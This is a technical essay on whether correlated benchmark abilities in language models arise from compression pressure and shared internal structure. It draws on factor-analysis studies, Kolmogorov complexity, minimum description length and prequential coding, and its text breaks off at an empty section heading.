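# Compression pressure and shared representations as an explanation of correlated language model abilities

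## Correlated abilities and the compression explanation

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers measure a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model that scores well on one benchmark usually scores well on most of the others, even though they test skills as varied as school arithmetic, medical genetics, Python programming and reading ambiguous sentences. There is no obvious reason why skill at one of these should come with skill at another.

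Language models' abilities may improve together because they depend on the same internal structure. Developers train the models to predict text, and predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well. Different kinds of text share many regularities, so a model that must compress them all may do best with structure that serves several purposes. The equivalence between prediction and compression is a theorem, but the rest of this explanation is conjecture. The conjecture bears on whether developers can improve or remove one ability without changing the others.

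### The observed correlations

The correlation between two benchmarks is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely their scores move together across models. To compute it, one rescales each benchmark's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplies each model's two rescaled scores, and averages the products. A correlation of 1 means the models lie on a rising straight line when one benchmark's scores are plotted against the other's, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Some studies use rank correlation, which applies the same calculation to the models' positions in each ranking and so ignores the uneven spacing of scores near a benchmark's ceiling.

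The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, and he proposed a single underlying quantity, g, to account for it. A simple equation expresses the idea. Let zⱼ stand for a test-taker's rescaled score on test j. Then

zⱼ = λⱼ g + eⱼ

where g is the test-taker's position on the general factor, the loading λⱼ is the strength with which test j depends on that factor, and eⱼ is whatever is peculiar to the test. If g has variance 1 and the peculiar parts are unrelated to g and to each other, the correlation between tests j and k is λⱼλₖ, and the factor accounts for a share λⱼ² of the variance in scores on test j. The average of λⱼ² over all the tests is the percentage that studies usually report as the size of the general factor.

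Ilić and Gignac (2024) ran an early large factor analysis of language models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face and cut the list to 591, because many entries were slight variations on one another. Scores on the 12 tests all correlated positively with one another, with coefficients from 0.35 to 0.99 and a mean of 0.73. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Both figures are higher than in humans, whose scores on mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, with a general factor that accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

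Some of that excess comes from the tests. Nine of the 12 scores drew on subsets of one multiple-choice examination, MMLU, and its three composites of factual knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. Several tests also had at least 1,000 questions, which averages out the noise that weakens correlations between people's test scores. Among the six shortest tests, the mean correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human range. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one (reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge), but the data supported only one narrower ability, combining knowledge and reading.

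Newer models and harder benchmarks give a similar result. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, instruction following and software tool use. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Its loadings ran from 0.77 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Squaring these loadings shows that the factor accounts for 59% of the variance between models on the first benchmark and 89% on the second.

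Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, took a snapshot of the same public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. It contained 96 configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Component figures tend to be a little higher than factor figures, because a component also includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. Zhu also held out four benchmarks of paid work and tool use, one at a time, and tried to predict the scores on each. The plain average of a model's other eleven scores accounted for 77% of the variance in the missing one.

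The strength of the correlation depends on which benchmarks are included. The research organisation Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. Similarity between tests therefore explains some of the correlation, but not much. The common factor explains less of the variance in a wider collection that includes tests of vision and computer use. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used such a collection, the first component captured only about half the variance. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models that were good at multi-step computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Haznitrama and colleagues found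 that accuracy on visual pattern puzzles correlated at just 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks across the models they examined.

A general factor can therefore be large without being the only factor. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using the answers of more than 4,000 models to the questions of six benchmarks. On a standard measure of misfit, where lower is better, six unrelated abilities did worst (0.09), followed by a single general factor (0.06) and a general factor with an additional independent factor for each benchmark (0.05). That last structure also predicted held-out answers with the smallest error. Researchers don't agree on how many further factors there are. Zhu notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models while Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60, and attributes the disagreement as much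 to the rules for deciding when a factor counts as to the data.

The factor may also change over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by release date and computed the first component separately for each period, using four benchmarks. It explained 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next half-year, and 64% after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The three groups contained only eight, seven and four models, too few to establish a trend, and the share stayed above 90% when all periods were pooled. The larger samples from 2026 do not suggest that the factor has disappeared.

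These figures don't show why the abilities are correlated. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical g, which summarizes correlations, from a psychological g, a real capacity that would produce them. Many psychologists have long accepted the statistical g while denying that the psychological one exists. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that positive correlations arise readily when each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them. For language models, Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

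### Tokens, pretraining and prediction loss

The compression explanation of how the deep world could come about starts with how language models are trained. A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this output with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more probable. Repeating this step over an enormous body of text produces a base model, which developers then usually tune further to follow instructions or to earn rewards for good answers.

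Pretraining lowers the prediction loss, which is the average surprise per token. If the model gave probability p to the token that occurred, the surprise of that token is −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, one with probability 1/1,024 carries 10, and one with probability 1 carries none. The model's probability for a document is the product of its probabilities for each successive token. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total surprise over a document is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives the whole document.

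Abilities are already correlated in base models, before any later tuning. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) collected benchmark scores for 77 openly available base models from 21 families and found that the first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation. Later tuning therefore cannot be the whole reason scores rise together. Pretraining is a sensible place to look for an explanation, although base models also differ in size and amount of training data.

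### Why prediction is compression

Lossless compression replaces a text with a shorter string of bits from which a receiver can recover the original exactly. The number of bits is the code length. Short codes are scarce, so a good scheme gives them to common texts and leaves the long ones for rare texts. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem of 1948 fixes the limit. If texts x occur with probability P(x), no scheme can use fewer bits on average than the entropy,

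H = the average of −log₂ P(x).

Nobody knows the true probabilities of human writing, so a compressor must rely on a model's estimate Q(x). Its average code length is the average of −log₂ Q(x) over texts as they really occur. This quantity, the cross-entropy, is never smaller than H, and any excess is due to imperfect prediction. Pretraining minimises exactly this cross-entropy. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) say in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that current training uses a "maximum-compression objective".

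Arithmetic coding is the practical method for turning predictions into bits. Sender and receiver hold the same model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for the actual first token, divides that slice among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. The more probable a token is, the wider the slice it leaves. The code is a binary fraction that identifies the final slice, and each halving of the slice's width adds about one binary digit. The receiver makes the same divisions and recovers each token by checking which slice contains the fraction. Apart from rounding in the arithmetic, the code is less than two bits longer than the ideal for a message of any length.

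Suppose a text of 12 characters consists of three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each based on the tokens before it. The surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the code length is 6 bits. In the interval picture, the first token might correspond to the interval from 0 to 1/2, the second to the part of that interval from 1/8 to 1/4, and the third to the part from 1/8 to 9/64. The final interval is 1/64 wide, the product of the three probabilities, and the six binary digits 001000 identify it.

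To compare models, researchers usually divide the code length by the number of characters, which gives bits per character (BPC). Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, write it for a text of N tokens and T characters as

BPC = [−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)] / T, with n = N.

In the example this is 6/12, or 0.5 BPC. The prediction loss is 6/3, or 2 bits per token. Dividing by characters lets us compare models that split text into different tokens. A second model might split the same 12 characters into four tokens and give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Its loss is lower, at 1.5 bits per token, but its code also takes 6 bits, so its BPC is the same.

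Conversely, any compressor implies a set of predictions, because a code of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2 to the power −L for the text. If one continuation of a text adds 3 bits to the compressed file and another adds 5, the implied probability of the first is four times that of the second. Delétang and colleagues used this to generate data from gzip, an ordinary file-compression program.

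They also measured how well language models compress data. Gzip reduced enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 download of English Wikipedia, to 32.3% of its original size, while Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.9%. A larger model, Chinchilla, compressed fragments of photographs to 43.4% and recorded speech to 16.4%, beating compressors designed for images and for sound, although its training data were mostly text.

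These percentages leave out the size of the model. A receiver needs Llama 2 to decode the file, and when Delétang and colleagues included the model at two bytes per parameter, the compressed Wikipedia text came to roughly 1,409% of its original size. The model's size per character of text shrinks as the same model compresses more text, so Huang and colleagues treat it as negligible. But the equivalence of prediction and compression concerns only the code length of the data. It holds for any model that outputs probabilities, whatever its size or internal organisation, even a giant table of memorised phrases.

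### History of the idea

Shannon connected compression and language prediction from the start, and in 1951 he estimated the entropy of printed English from how well people could guess the next letter of a passage. In 1999 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test for artificial intelligence, arguing that predicting text well takes the kind of knowledge people bring to reading it. Marcus Hutter, a theorist of universal prediction who later co-wrote *Language Modeling Is Compression*, founded the Hutter Prize in 2006 for compressing an extract of Wikipedia. Pretraining does not count the size of the model, but the prize counts the size of the decompression program along with the compressed data, so an entrant cannot win by hiding the text in the program.

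### The argument in seven premises

The step from "training is compression" to "abilities rise together and cannot be pulled apart" takes several further claims.

1. Prediction is compression. A lower prediction loss on a text is a shorter code for that text.

2. Short descriptions reuse structure. Recipes, invoices and physics problems all involve arithmetic. A description of all three comes out shorter if it gives the rules of arithmetic once than if it gives them three times.

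3. Real training favours short descriptions. This tendency may be called compression pressure, and it has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading only the data's code length counts, and pretraining lowers that by design. On the strong reading the description of the model counts too, so that training prefers a compact solution to a sprawling one with the same loss. The case for reuse leans on the strong reading, because a model with room to spare could store the rules of arithmetic three times and pay nothing for it in prediction loss.

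4. The structure reused is a world model or a common representation. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes an input. A world model is more specific: an internal encoding of the state and rules of whatever produced the text, which the network can use to answer more than one question about it. Reuse alone guarantees neither. A model could economise by sharing spelling and grammar and still have nothing in common between its chemistry and its law.

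5. Better compression brings better scores. Huang and colleagues found that average benchmark scores rise almost linearly as BPC falls, but the argument needs the better compression to be the reason for the better scores.

6. Sharing inside models explains correlation between models. Shared structure means that two abilities depend on the same component or representation within one network. A correlation is a fact about a population of networks, and could also come from a common cause such as larger training budgets.

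7. Shared abilities cannot be separated by targeted training, meaning any choice of data or training method intended to raise, remove or prevent one ability and leave the others as they are.

The equivalence of prediction and compression is a mathematical identity, but the other premises are empirical and can fail separately. Networks might use much of the same structure for different abilities, yet the correlations between abilities might come mostly from differences in training budgets. Two abilities might also rely on the same representation but respond differently to training because each needs other representations that they don't share. For the same reason, a strong general factor in existing models, trained with existing methods, does not establish how far a developer could separate two abilities by trying.

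The claim about targeted training matters most to anyone who wants safety-relevant skills, such as finding errors in another model's work, to develop before dangerous ones, such as helping to make weapons. If the claim is true, improving the safety-relevant skills also improves the dangerous ones, and removing a dangerous skill damages useful ones. If it is false, or true only of some pairs of abilities, developers can partly control which skills develop first.

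## Why a short description reuses shared structure

The code length of a text does not include the length of the model that decodes it. A full count includes both the rules that account for part of the text and the details those rules do not cover. Kolmogorov complexity and the two-part code both measure this total. With either, one can work out when one description of two bodies of text is shorter than two separate descriptions, and by how much.

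### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. The program must contain any dictionary, formula or table it uses, so these count towards its length.

Regular strings have low Kolmogorov complexity (K). As Grünwald and Vitányi explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008), a short loop prints 10,000 ones, and a program of fixed size prints as many digits of π as requested. The digits of π look patternless, but K depends only on the length of the shortest program that prints the string, not on whether anyone can see the pattern.

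A string of fair coin tosses almost never has a short program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. For k = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand. Most data are less compressible than the digits of π but more compressible than fair coin tosses. If a coin lands tails four times in five, a record of 10,000 tosses takes about 7,200 bits, because a program can use the bias to shorten the record but must still specify which tosses came up heads.

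### The two-part code

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, separates the rule from the details. Given data D, it selects the hypothesis H with the smallest total

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. If H assigns probabilities, L(D | H) equals −log₂ P(D | H), the same total surprise that pretraining lowers.

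Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the balance between a simple model and small errors with a curve fitted to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors, and each error takes bits to correct. A curve that bends through every point leaves no errors but needs as many coefficients as there are points. A fairly simple curve that misses most points by a little usually gives the shortest total description. Similarly, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string is, up to a constant, the smallest total of the bits that describe a machine and the bits of input that make that machine print the string.

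For a language model, H is the trained network and D is the text. The weak reading of compression pressure includes only L(D | H), while the strong reading also includes L(H).

### The saving from a joint description

Let K(X,Y) be the length of the shortest program that prints two datasets X and Y. One way to print both is to run the shortest program for X and then the shortest program for Y, so

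K(X,Y) ≤ K(X) + K(Y) + c

where c covers the instruction to run one program after the other. If every program marks its own end, c is a constant. If not, c grows with the logarithm of the programs' length, which is still tiny for large datasets. The gap between the two sides, leaving out c, is the algorithmic mutual information:

I(X:Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X,Y).

It is the number of bits that a joint description saves. A second reading of the same quantity uses conditional complexity. K(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that prints Y when it can read X for free, and a chain rule connects it to the joint complexity:

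K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y | X), up to a logarithmic term.

One direction of the chain rule is easy to prove, since a program for X followed by a program that turns X into Y prints both. It is difficult to prove that no joint program is appreciably shorter, and Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin were the first to do so, according to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Substituting the chain rule into the definition of I(X:Y), the saving from a joint description, gives I(X:Y) = K(Y) − K(Y | X), which is the number of bits by which X shortens the description of Y. The definition treats X and Y alike, so Y shortens the description of X by the same amount.

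### Sutskever's argument for pretraining

Developers train a language model to predict text, but it isn't obvious why this should make it good at the tasks they want it to do. When training examples come with the right answers, statistical theory guarantees that a learner with low error on enough examples will also have low error on new ones from the same source. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, looked for a comparable guarantee for data without answers and presented the result in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley.

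Suppose a compressor receives a large body of unlabelled text, X, joined end to end with a file of examples of some task, Y. A good enough compressor will use patterns in X to shorten Y, and the joined file will take no more bits than the two files compressed separately. If it takes fewer, the difference comes from structure that the compressor found in both.

The best possible compressor is the one that outputs the shortest program. For any computable compressor C,

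K(X) < |C(X)| + K(C) + a constant

where |C(X)| is the length of C's output. A program can always consist of C's own code followed by C's output, so the shortest program cannot be much longer than that. The same reasoning works when both sides can read X, which gives K(Y | X) < |C(Y | X)| + K(C) + a constant. No method can therefore extract much more help from X than the shortest program does. If X is random noise, K(Y | X) is about as large as K(Y), but then no other method could have got anything out of X either.

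A network can't take in its entire training corpus as input each time it attempts a task. It doesn't need to, because by the chain rule the shortest joint description of X and Y already contains, in effect, the shortest description of Y given X. Developers already do something close to joint compression when they pool their data and adjust the network to make the whole pool more probable. Finally, Sutskever views gradient descent, which changes a network's parameters in small steps to lower the loss, as a search through the programs the network can run. On this view, larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor.

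The bound on K, its conditional version and the chain rule are theorems. The equality of surprise and code length is also a theorem, but it covers only L(D | H). The link to gradient descent is an analogy. Sutskever called it "very clearly not universally applicable" and said the biggest gap was in the search procedure. What a network learns early persists and affects what it learns later, but the shortest program for a dataset does not depend on the order in which the data arrive.

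Sutskever used images as evidence because one can explain next-word prediction without mentioning compression. OpenAI's 2020 model iGPT learned to predict the next pixel of a picture. As its predictions improved, a simple classifier became more accurate at identifying the object in the picture from the network's internal activity. This result is consistent with the argument, but it doesn't show that the network had found a short description.

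The argument also doesn't establish how large the benefit is. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance on it, and notes that access to a pretrained model can shorten this program but never lengthen it. This holds for any model and any task because the program can ignore the model. How much pretraining helps depends on how much structure X and Y share.

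### When one routine can serve two corpora

Suppose a compact description of either a corpus of invoices or a corpus of physics problems needs a 10,000-bit arithmetic routine and 5,000 bits specific to that corpus (these numbers are invented). Two separate descriptions take 30,000 bits. A joint description contains the routine once and adds 500 bits per corpus to specify which numbers to pass to it and where the answer goes, for a total of 21,000 bits.

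Suppose the two corpora do arithmetic somewhat differently. Invoices round every line to the nearest cent and apply taxes in a fixed order, while physics problems carry units and keep a certain number of significant figures. If the common routine needs 6,000 bits of exceptions to fit each corpus, the joint description grows by 12,000 bits.

| Bits | Two routines | One shared routine | One shared routine with exceptions |
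|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Peculiar material | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Calls to the routine | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Exceptions | 0 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 21,000 | 33,000 |

Two routines, each made for its own corpus, are now the shorter choice. The balance tips when the exceptions reach 9,000 bits in all.

The number of corpora matters too. With n corpora, a routine of R bits, and c bits of calls and e bits of exceptions per corpus, sharing saves

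(n − 1)R − n(c + e)

bits. For two corpora with 6,000 bits of exceptions each, this is −3,000. For three such corpora it is 20,000 − 19,500, or 500 bits, and sharing pays again. As long as the calls and exceptions together cost less than the routine, some number of corpora will make a common routine worthwhile. Varied training data can thus favour general routines, but only if the corpora really need much the same one.

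Library learning software, which searches a collection of programs for functions they could share, applies this accounting in practice. *babble* (2022) describes a system that includes the function library in the collection's total size. In one example, the total shrinks from 208 units of program syntax to 72. A function that only one program could use would increase the total, so the system leaves it out. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) points out that such systems choose functions for how well they compress the programs already seen, and proposes that people choose with future tasks in mind. MDL also scores a routine only by how well it compresses the data at hand, so any wider usefulness is a by-product.

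In the first version of the example, all 9,000 bits saved come from L(H), so there is a reason to share only under the strong reading of compression pressure.

### When neither corpus can pay for the routine alone

A description can omit arithmetic and treat the results of calculations as unpredictable digits, which adds the bits needed to encode them to L(D | H). Suppose that the same 10,000-bit routine saves 0.5 bit per use on these digits, after subtracting the bits needed to call it, and that each corpus contains 12,000 uses.

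In either corpus alone, the routine saves 6,000 bits but takes 10,000 bits to describe, so the shortest description leaves it out and predicts less accurately. In the pooled corpora, 24,000 uses save 12,000 bits, which is 2,000 more than the routine takes to describe, so the shortest description includes it. If adding up an invoice and solving a physics problem both depend on this routine, the two abilities appear together or not at all. If the invoices were taken out of the pool, the shortest description would again omit the routine, and the ability to do the arithmetic in the physics problems would be lost too.

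This all-or-nothing result depends on the particular numbers. If the invoices alone contained 30,000 uses, the routine would save more length than it adds, and the physics problems could reuse it with almost no further increase in length. A smaller routine that could add but not divide might save more than it adds in just one corpus. Real abilities could therefore arrive in stages, or in one domain well before the other.

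Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested the trade-off behind this example on neural networks. In their theory, a learner pays a fixed cost for its model and a further cost for each training example that grows with the model's errors. It should switch from a simple model to a more complex one when

number of examples > extra bits for the model / bits saved per example.

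With the numbers above, the threshold is 10,000 / 0.5, or 20,000 uses.

The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. They could use its shape, its colour, which often matched the right answer, or small watermarks, which were very informative but took a lot of memorising. Marty and colleagues varied the reliability and complexity of these cues, calculated how much data it would take for the shortest description to switch cues, and compared this with the amount at which trained networks switched. The predicted and observed amounts correlated at 0.976 across configurations, though the networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts. The experiment supports the trade-off between model complexity and data, but because it used only one task, it does not test whether the needs of two abilities combine to determine what a network learns.

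One of its results points away from sharing. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on the digit's shape, which is valid everywhere, but with more data they switched to the watermarks, which differ between image sources. The same can happen with arithmetic. If a separate routine for invoices adds 10,000 bits to the description but saves 0.1 bit per use compared with the general routine, it shortens the total once it has been used more than 100,000 times. Adding new kinds of text that need arithmetic favours the general routine, but adding enough invoices can justify a separate one.

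### Cases where sharing fails or misleads

MDL predicts sharing only to the extent that the data have structure in common, and a joint description can save at most I(X:Y). The mathematics does not imply that all abilities share structure. Some pairs of tasks have almost none in common, and in other pairs the shared information does not behave as one might expect.

If 1,000 employees have locker numbers chosen arbitrarily from 1,024 possibilities, a table of those numbers takes 10,000 bits. A table of catalogue numbers for 1,000 paintings, chosen the same way, takes another 10,000. A joint description can reuse the code for looking up a row, and perhaps the rules for spelling names, but these are a small fraction of the total, so it still takes about 20,000 bits. Much factual knowledge is similarly arbitrary. Yet the three composites of factual knowledge that Ilić and Gignac examined correlated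 almost perfectly across models. To the extent that the facts are arbitrary, shared structure can't explain this correlation, and differences in model size or training data are a more likely explanation.

Other tasks follow the same rule but use opposite conventions. British and American texts rely on the same calendar, with the same month lengths and leap years, but 3/4 means 3 April in a British text and March 4 in an American one. A joint description needs the calendar only once, plus a few bits for the order of day and month. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that processing a string with a computable function cannot create mutual information. Swapping day and month is computable, and doing it twice restores the original, so the swap can't destroy mutual information either, apart from the few bits that describe it.

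MDL therefore favours a common calendar even though many correct answers in one corpus are wrong in the other. A model that uses a common calendar but is poor at identifying which convention applies could get better at American dates while getting worse at British ones, so shared structure doesn't guarantee that scores rise together. The comparison with invoices and physics problems also shows that sharing depends on how briefly one can describe the difference between two tasks, even if that difference changes thousands of answers.

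A shared routine can also be short but too slow to run. Given a routine for multiplication, a few more lines of code will find the prime factors of any number by trying every product until one matches. Factoring therefore adds very little to multiplication as measured by K, but the search would take far too long for numbers of several hundred digits. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it would need a different and probably longer method, which might have little in common with multiplication. The essay *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* says the most notable limitation of Sutskever's theory is that it ignores running time. Limiting the time also weakens the step from joint to conditional compression. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that compressing Y with the help of X can then be much more demanding than compressing without such help.

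Describing two objects together can save many bits even when the saving doesn't come from a separate common part. Romashchenko and Zimand (2017), in *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory*, give the example of a random line and a random point on it, in a finite plane where each coordinate can take 2ⁿ values. The line and the point each take 2n bits to describe: n each for the line's slope and intercept, and n for each of the point's coordinates. Given the line, one coordinate is enough to find the point, so the two together take 3n bits instead of 4n, and their mutual information is the n bits saved.

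The joint description saves these n bits by using the whole line to locate the point, because the line and the point have no n-bit piece in common. *Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning* (2015) states that no string of about n bits leaves only about n more bits needed to describe the line and about n more to describe the point. *Information Distance* (2010) distinguishes mutual information from "common information", which can be very low even when mutual information is high. In a network, this kind of saving could mean that one ability builds on the whole mechanism behind another, with no separate module that serves both.

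### Uncomputability and the arbitrary constant

One objection is that no program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order, find the first one with a K of at least a billion bits, and print it. The second program would need only a fixed amount of code, plus a few dozen bits to state the number one billion. A program of perhaps a few thousand bits would then print a string whose shortest program has at least a billion bits, which is a contradiction.

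K also depends on the programming language. A program in one general-purpose language will run in another with a translator added, so the two values of K differ by at most the translator's length for any string. This constant is negligible for a corpus of trillions of characters, but not for a 10,000-bit arithmetic routine. In a language with arithmetic built in, neither corpus in the example needs the routine, and the 9,000-bit saving disappears. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) notes a similar limitation of its own theorem, which is that constant and logarithmic terms can decide whether mutual information counts as positive, so a rigorous test would need a threshold larger than those terms.

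The usual reply, which Grünwald sets out, is to use less expressive codes whose lengths one can calculate. Any working code gives an upper bound on K. For example, a 21,000-bit joint description shows that K(X,Y) is at most 21,000 bits plus the size of the decoder. But every such code misses some regularities. In an example from *babble*, a system that compares only the written form of programs does not detect that 2 + 1 and 1 + 3 both add one to something, because it lacks the rule that the order of addition doesn't matter.

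This reply works for the length of a single description but less well for mutual information, which is a difference between lengths. Upper bounds on K(X), K(Y) and K(X,Y) do not bound that difference from above or below. Gzip, for example, looks for repetitions only within the last 32 kilobytes. Given two identical files of 100 kilobytes of random data, it saves nothing by compressing them together, although the second file is entirely redundant. Given two copies of the first 10,000 digits of π, it saves more than 30,000 bits. A program of a few thousand bits at most can print those digits, so the true mutual information can't be larger than that. Gzip overestimates it because it fails to compress either file well on its own.

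Any measured saving therefore depends on the code, and L(H) can be long in one code and short in another. For a neural network, the architecture and the training procedure determine which functions are easy to reach, and so which descriptions count as short. Whether one shared arithmetic routine is "shorter" than two in that sense depends on training and can't be derived from the mathematics of K.

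## Whether neural network training favours short descriptions

The prediction loss measures only L(D | H), so a network with duplicate routines can have the same loss as one that shares them. If the strong reading of compression pressure is true, something other than the loss must make training favour compact networks.

### How much the loss leaves out

Chinchilla, which compressed photographs to 43.4% of their raw size and speech to 16.4%, has 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each they fill 140 gigabytes, and each of the test datasets fills one. When Delétang and colleagues added the weights, the compressed photographs came to 14,048% of their raw size and the speech to 14,021%. (The table with these totals starts from slightly worse rates, 48.0% and 21.0%, than the paper's abstract does, but next to the weights the difference is trivial.)

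The size of the weights matters less as the amount of data grows. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla compresses Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its size, while LZMA2, an ordinary file compressor, compresses it to 23.0%. Chinchilla saves about 0.15 gigabytes more per gigabyte of text, so it offsets its 140 gigabytes of weights after roughly 950 gigabytes of text. A 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla compresses the same text to 10.2%, so the larger model saves only another 0.019 gigabytes per gigabyte. It would need far more text, over 6,600 gigabytes, to offset its extra 126 gigabytes of weights.

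A learner that minimised the total size of the model and the compressed text would choose the smaller of two models for any corpus below a certain size. Delétang and colleagues trained small networks on Wikipedia and found that, for each amount of text, this total fell as the networks grew and then rose again. Prediction loss alone gives no reason to stop enlarging the network where the total is smallest.

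Two bytes per parameter is surely too high an estimate of a network's description length, though. The parameter count sets an upper limit, and the true length may be far lower. A network with billions of parameters has a short description if it starts from random values and trains on only a few examples, because anyone with the seed of the random number generator, the training program and those examples can rebuild it exactly. General-purpose compressors do not find such short descriptions. For example, gzip reduced the parameters of a 38-million-parameter network only to 92.2% of their original size.

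### Prequential coding

Prequential coding is the standard reply to the objection that the weights are too large, because the sender never transmits them. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and training program. The sender encodes the first batch of text with the untrained network's predictions, which takes many bits because the predictions are poor. The receiver decodes the batch, and both sides train their networks on it in exactly the same way. They then use the resulting networks, which are identical and slightly better, to encode and decode the second batch, and repeat the process to the end of the corpus.

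Write Pₜ for the network after t batches and Xₜ for the next batch. The total code length is

L_preq = −log₂ P₀(X₀) − log₂ P₁(X₁) − … − log₂ P_T₋₁(X_T₋₁)

plus the length of the training program, which is tiny by comparison. Each term is the loss on a batch that the network has not yet trained on. In a single pass through the data, developers compute these losses anyway, so the prequential code length is the area under the training loss curve.

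By the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained network, so the code must contain the information in the weights as well as the text. If the receiver had started with the final network, the text would have taken only −log₂ P_T(X₀) − … − log₂ P_T(X_T₋₁) bits. Subtracting this from the total gives the extra bits needed because the receiver started without that network, which is an estimate of the information in the weights.

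Suppose a corpus has four blocks of 1,000 tokens, and the network's loss on each block as it arrives is 10, 6, 4 and 3 bits per token. The prequential code then takes 23,000 bits. If the final network encodes the whole corpus at 3 bits per token, that takes 12,000 bits, which leaves 11,000 bits for what the network learned. On a graph of loss against tokens seen, those 11,000 bits are the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

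Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use this area as "a simple heuristic measurement" of structural information, the learnable part of a dataset's description. It is only a heuristic because nobody can send those 11,000 bits alone and have the receiver rebuild the network. Every bit of the message encodes text, and no separate portion of it encodes the weights. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, also split the expected length of the prequential code into two sums:

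the entropy of each batch + the network's remaining error on each batch.

The entropy keeps accumulating after the network stops learning, because even a perfect predictor needs bits for unpredictable details. The second sum includes the network's full distance from perfect prediction at every step, although the network closes only a little of that distance in one step. So the prequential code can be far longer than the shortest description of the network.

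Still, duplicating a routine increases the prequential code length, which is the area under the loss curve, even if the final loss is the same. A network that learns arithmetic from invoices and reuses it for physics problems predicts those problems fairly well from the first one. A network that has to learn a second routine has a high loss on physics until that routine works, and this loss adds to the code length. In a mixed corpus, a shared routine is also trained on both kinds of text rather than only one.

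This pressure towards sharing acts on the speed of learning, which gradient descent does not directly optimise. Each step lowers the loss on the current batch, whether or not that makes later batches easier to learn. But developers compare architectures and training settings partly by how quickly the loss falls, so they select for a small area under the loss curve. How far that selection favours networks with shared components has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from code lengths alone.

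### Learning in context

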